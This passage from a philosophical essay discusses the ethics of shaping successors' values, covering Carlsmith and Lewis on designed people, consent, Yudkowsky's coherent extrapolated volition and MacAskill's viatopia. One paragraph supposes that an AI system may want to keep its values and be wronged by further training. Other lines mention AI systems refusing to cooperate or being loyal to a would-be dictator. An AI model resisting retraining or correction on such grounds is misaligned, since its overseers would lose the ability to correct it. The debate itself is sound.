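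Now suppose Bob has a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, and you created him because you predicted that he would choose joy. On Lewis's account this makes him weak, since you settled his choice in advance. Carlsmith replies that nobody is holding a gun to Bob's head, and no device in his brain shocks him when he thinks about paperclips. He can deliberate for as long as he likes, and he chooses joy because he loves it. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because your values suited its plans, you would be as free to quit your job as you were before. Carlsmith relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. Someone who rejects compatibilism may call Bob unfree, but must say the same of people whose values came from genes and accident.

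This answers the claim that designed people must be slaves, but it doesn't show that every designer avoids domination. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Each copy may be as free as Bob in the compatibilist's sense. It also seems to matter whether the maker keeps control afterwards. If she can rewrite Bob whenever he disappoints her, he lives at her mercy even if she never does it. By this test, Lewis's planners would dominate their contemporaries more than people born centuries later, unless the planners left behind institutions or machines to enforce their choices.

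### Whom could we ask?

Adults can agree to let someone try to change their minds. Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they consent, understand what they are getting into and are free to stay away. He also cares about the method, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain directly. A woman who joins a religious community or falls in love can't consent to the values she will end up with, because she doesn't know what they will be, but she can consent to the process if she is able to leave. Her approval afterwards is weaker evidence, since thorough brainwashing would also produce approval.

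Changing someone's values doesn't always require their consent. Carlsmith describes a Nazi about to kill five children. Your only weapon is a dart containing a drug that will permanently make him kind. He would never agree to it, but Carlsmith thinks you may fire it anyway, and that the dart is probably better than a bullet. The attack justifies this, and a difference in values alone would not, so you may not fire the dart at a neighbour who is peacefully stacking boxes of paperclips. A drug that wore off after an hour would be easier to justify, if it protected the children equally well.

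Young children have few settled values. A mother deciding whether to teach her son generosity might wonder if he is really a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would despise the lesson. Carlsmith thinks her question may have no answer, because a child is still partly unformed. Asking what a much cleverer version of the baby would want doesn't help either. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warned that extrapolating babies in this way might turn them into "super-infants", since the expectation that they will become human adults comes from their genes and parents, not their own minds.

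A child can therefore consent to her upbringing only gradually, as she becomes able to question and reject what she learned. It also helps if no one person controls the result, as Lewis's example of obstinate nurses suggests. A reader of Carlsmith's essay made a similar point about art, which may be a mild form of brainwashing, but other artists can counter it and audiences can ignore it.

Selection means choosing which people will exist, for example by picking the embryo most likely to grow into a gentle adult. We cannot ask these people beforehand whether they agree. Bob's gladness afterwards counts for something, but it isn't enough to justify the choice, since the dictator's loyal copies would be glad too. Others may also have reason to object, including people already alive who must share the world with the newcomers. A government that selected an entire generation would need the public's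 permission, though a parent who selects one gentle child hardly does.

Designing new minds combines these difficulties. AI developers sometimes say that they are creating a new mind, Bob, rather than rewiring an existing one, Alice. Carlsmith doubts that this describes current training, which repeatedly adjusts a system that already exists. The system may come to have values it wants to keep, and further training would then put it in Alice's position, assuming it can be wronged at all. Its consent would do little to justify that training if earlier training had made it agreeable. Carlsmith thinks it is easier to justify changing such a system so that it respects other people's boundaries, when no other safe and peaceful method is available, than to justify changing it further until it is an ideal servant.

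If people troubled by this leave successors' values alone, other people with no better claim will shape them, or chance and natural selection will. Carlsmith grants that nature, unlike a tyrant, doesn't oppress anyone, but he sees no reason to leave the outcome to it, since it produced smallpox and dementia.

### Fred's diamond

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", so that the people who build it avoid imposing their own values through it. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would give him box B. The AI would work out what humanity wants in roughly the same way, by predicting what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where those predicted wishes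 agree.

In Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might wish not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would keep people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own pizza.

In the original proposal, Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not urge cheesecake on us, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the supply. If the AI found no coherent wishes, it should fail visibly and safely.

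The proposal has an advantage over a fixed list of principles, which could lock in its writers' mistakes. Ancient Greeks who wrote their own values into an AI, for example, might have committed the world to glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky asked what he would advise terrorists to do if they were building such an AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would want them to consult the wiser selves of everybody, including their enemies, so he thought he should do the same. The AI could even shut itself down if people's wiser selves did not want it.

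But people would live under judgments they had not yet made and might never make. Yudkowsky recognized this danger when one human claims to know what another really wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's true wishes better. Yet he was willing to trust a well-tested AI to make much longer predictions about what people would want. A woman horrified by what the AI did might be unable to check that her wiser self really approved.

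Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome once and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800, shown the America of 2000, might have rejected it because of interracial marriage. The veto would protect living people from a faulty prediction, but it would also let them block moral progress they can't yet recognize.

### Who gets a wiser self?

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating the wishes of everyone alive, including babies and members of uncontacted tribes, but not those of animals or the dead. He argues that our wiser selves will give animals a say if they deserve one, and that animals' extrapolated wishes might be appalling. He admits that programmers could give the same reasons for consulting only themselves, so he relies heavily on a political argument. Animals don't support the project and won't accuse anyone of seizing the world.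 Living humans might do either, and including all of them is a simple rule they could agree on.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky's reasons for including all of humanity extend to some AI systems with other values. Those reasons were fairness, cooperation and acting as you would want others to act in your place. Carlsmith thinks they plausibly also cover AI systems that matter morally and are at least as intelligent as humans, if humans already share the world with such systems. Excluding them merely because they aren't human would be prejudice, and the argument that their values would make the future worse by our standards would also justify excluding many humans and, taken far enough, everyone except the programmers.

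Yudkowsky's political argument supports the same conclusion, since a capable AI system, unlike a cow, could protest or refuse to cooperate. Giving each copy of a system its own share of influence would be a problem, because a company that ran a billion copies might claim a billion shares. People could also dispute how to divide influence among humans. A reader of Arbital observed that rich people might want influence in proportion to what they already have, while a mother of many children might want future generations counted.

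Carlsmith excludes some sets of values, including those of would-be murderers and of people who demand to own suffering slaves. Yudkowsky had worried that most people, perhaps 90%, might choose a world where they could own artificial people and hurt them, even at their wisest. His remedy is to let the wiser selves of the project's contributors accept or reject the result of the AI's calculation. If they reject it, the AI calculates again, ignoring the parts of people's wills that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

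This gives a small group a veto, though for a good purpose. Including the artificial people from the start might protect them more directly, since they would be unlikely to choose their own enslavement. But if their makers had designed them to enjoy it, even wiser versions of them might not object.

### A waystation

Under Yudkowsky's scheme, a machine predicts where reflection would lead, whereas MacAskill would rather put society in a good position to do the reflecting itself. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes viatopia as an intermediate state in which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be.

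He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims at it. Later generations have found most such ideals repellent, and he expects future generations to feel the same about ours. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", which means solving the most urgent problems one by one. He argues that this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, faster progress in AI might cure diseases sooner, but slower progress would leave more time to become wise.

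MacAskill borrows from Rawls the idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever their other goals. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He thinks that to steer well, a society should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and arrange its debates so that better arguments tend to win. It must be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

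His earlier essay on practical proposals suggests how to start. Besides delaying claims to space, Forethought wants to keep options open by preventing dictatorship. AI systems might be loyal to a single leader or have loyalties that nobody can detect. Governments could therefore require them to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could buy military AI from several suppliers. Countries could also agree to slow AI development and share its benefits. Temporary agreements may be easier to reach than permanent ones. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network, began under interim terms, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

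The steering measures go further and include giving AI systems good values as well as keeping them under control, deciding what rights they should have, and designing the governance of any project that builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans). MacAskill thinks such a project might end up deciding what happens to the whole world. He warns that many of these ideas may prove mistaken or even harmful.

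### Liberalism under another name?

Much of this sounds like ordinary liberalism, and a critic might say that viatopia is liberal restraint with a new name. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book, welcomed his support for free speech and fairly free migration, and suggested that his outlook should appeal to people who favour limited government and free markets.

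The paperclip world shows why restraint isn't enough. Its people already do everything restraint requires, but if paperclips are worthless, their world is not on track for a near-best future. A free society whose citizens never examined their values might also satisfy restraint, and MacAskill would want to encourage them to start. Nozick's minimal state could not tax anyone to pay for that. A defender of viatopia could not simply leave the steering to free markets either, because a market outcome can be efficient, in the economist's sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, even when one person owns nearly everything.

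The opposite objection, that viatopia relies on an unstated view of the good, is harder to dismiss. A monastic order may think that abundance corrupts, and people who are sure of God's plan may see no merit in keeping other plans open. The paperclip-lovers would welcome wealth, science and trade, but would have reason to resist any programme that encouraged reflection, since they might stop loving paperclips. Saying that better arguments should win presupposes some standard for judging arguments, and speaking of a near-best future presupposes that some futures are better than others.

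Viatopia therefore includes a view of the good, though a much less detailed one than a utopia would need. Having such a view doesn't by itself dominate successors. A school can give pupils the means to reject its own outlook if it teaches them to test arguments, rather than teaching a creed and hiding the alternatives. Lewis would be only partly satisfied, because he approved of reform from within a tradition, as when a poet changes the language that formed him, but thought an open mind about the ultimate foundations of morality was "idiocy". Still, unlike his Conditioners, teachers who let the same debate overturn their own views would not be standing above what they taught.

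Stability is the hardest demand to reconcile with leaving successors free. In two centuries, a majority might vote, after an honest debate, to end all debate and raise every child in one faith. Founders who had made this impossible would have bound that majority without its consent, while founders who had allowed it would have let the majority do to everyone born afterwards what Lewis feared. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested letting each generation revoke whatever it inherits, as long as it doesn't stop the next from doing the same. The majority could then adopt the faith for itself, but it would have to leave its children able to give it up.
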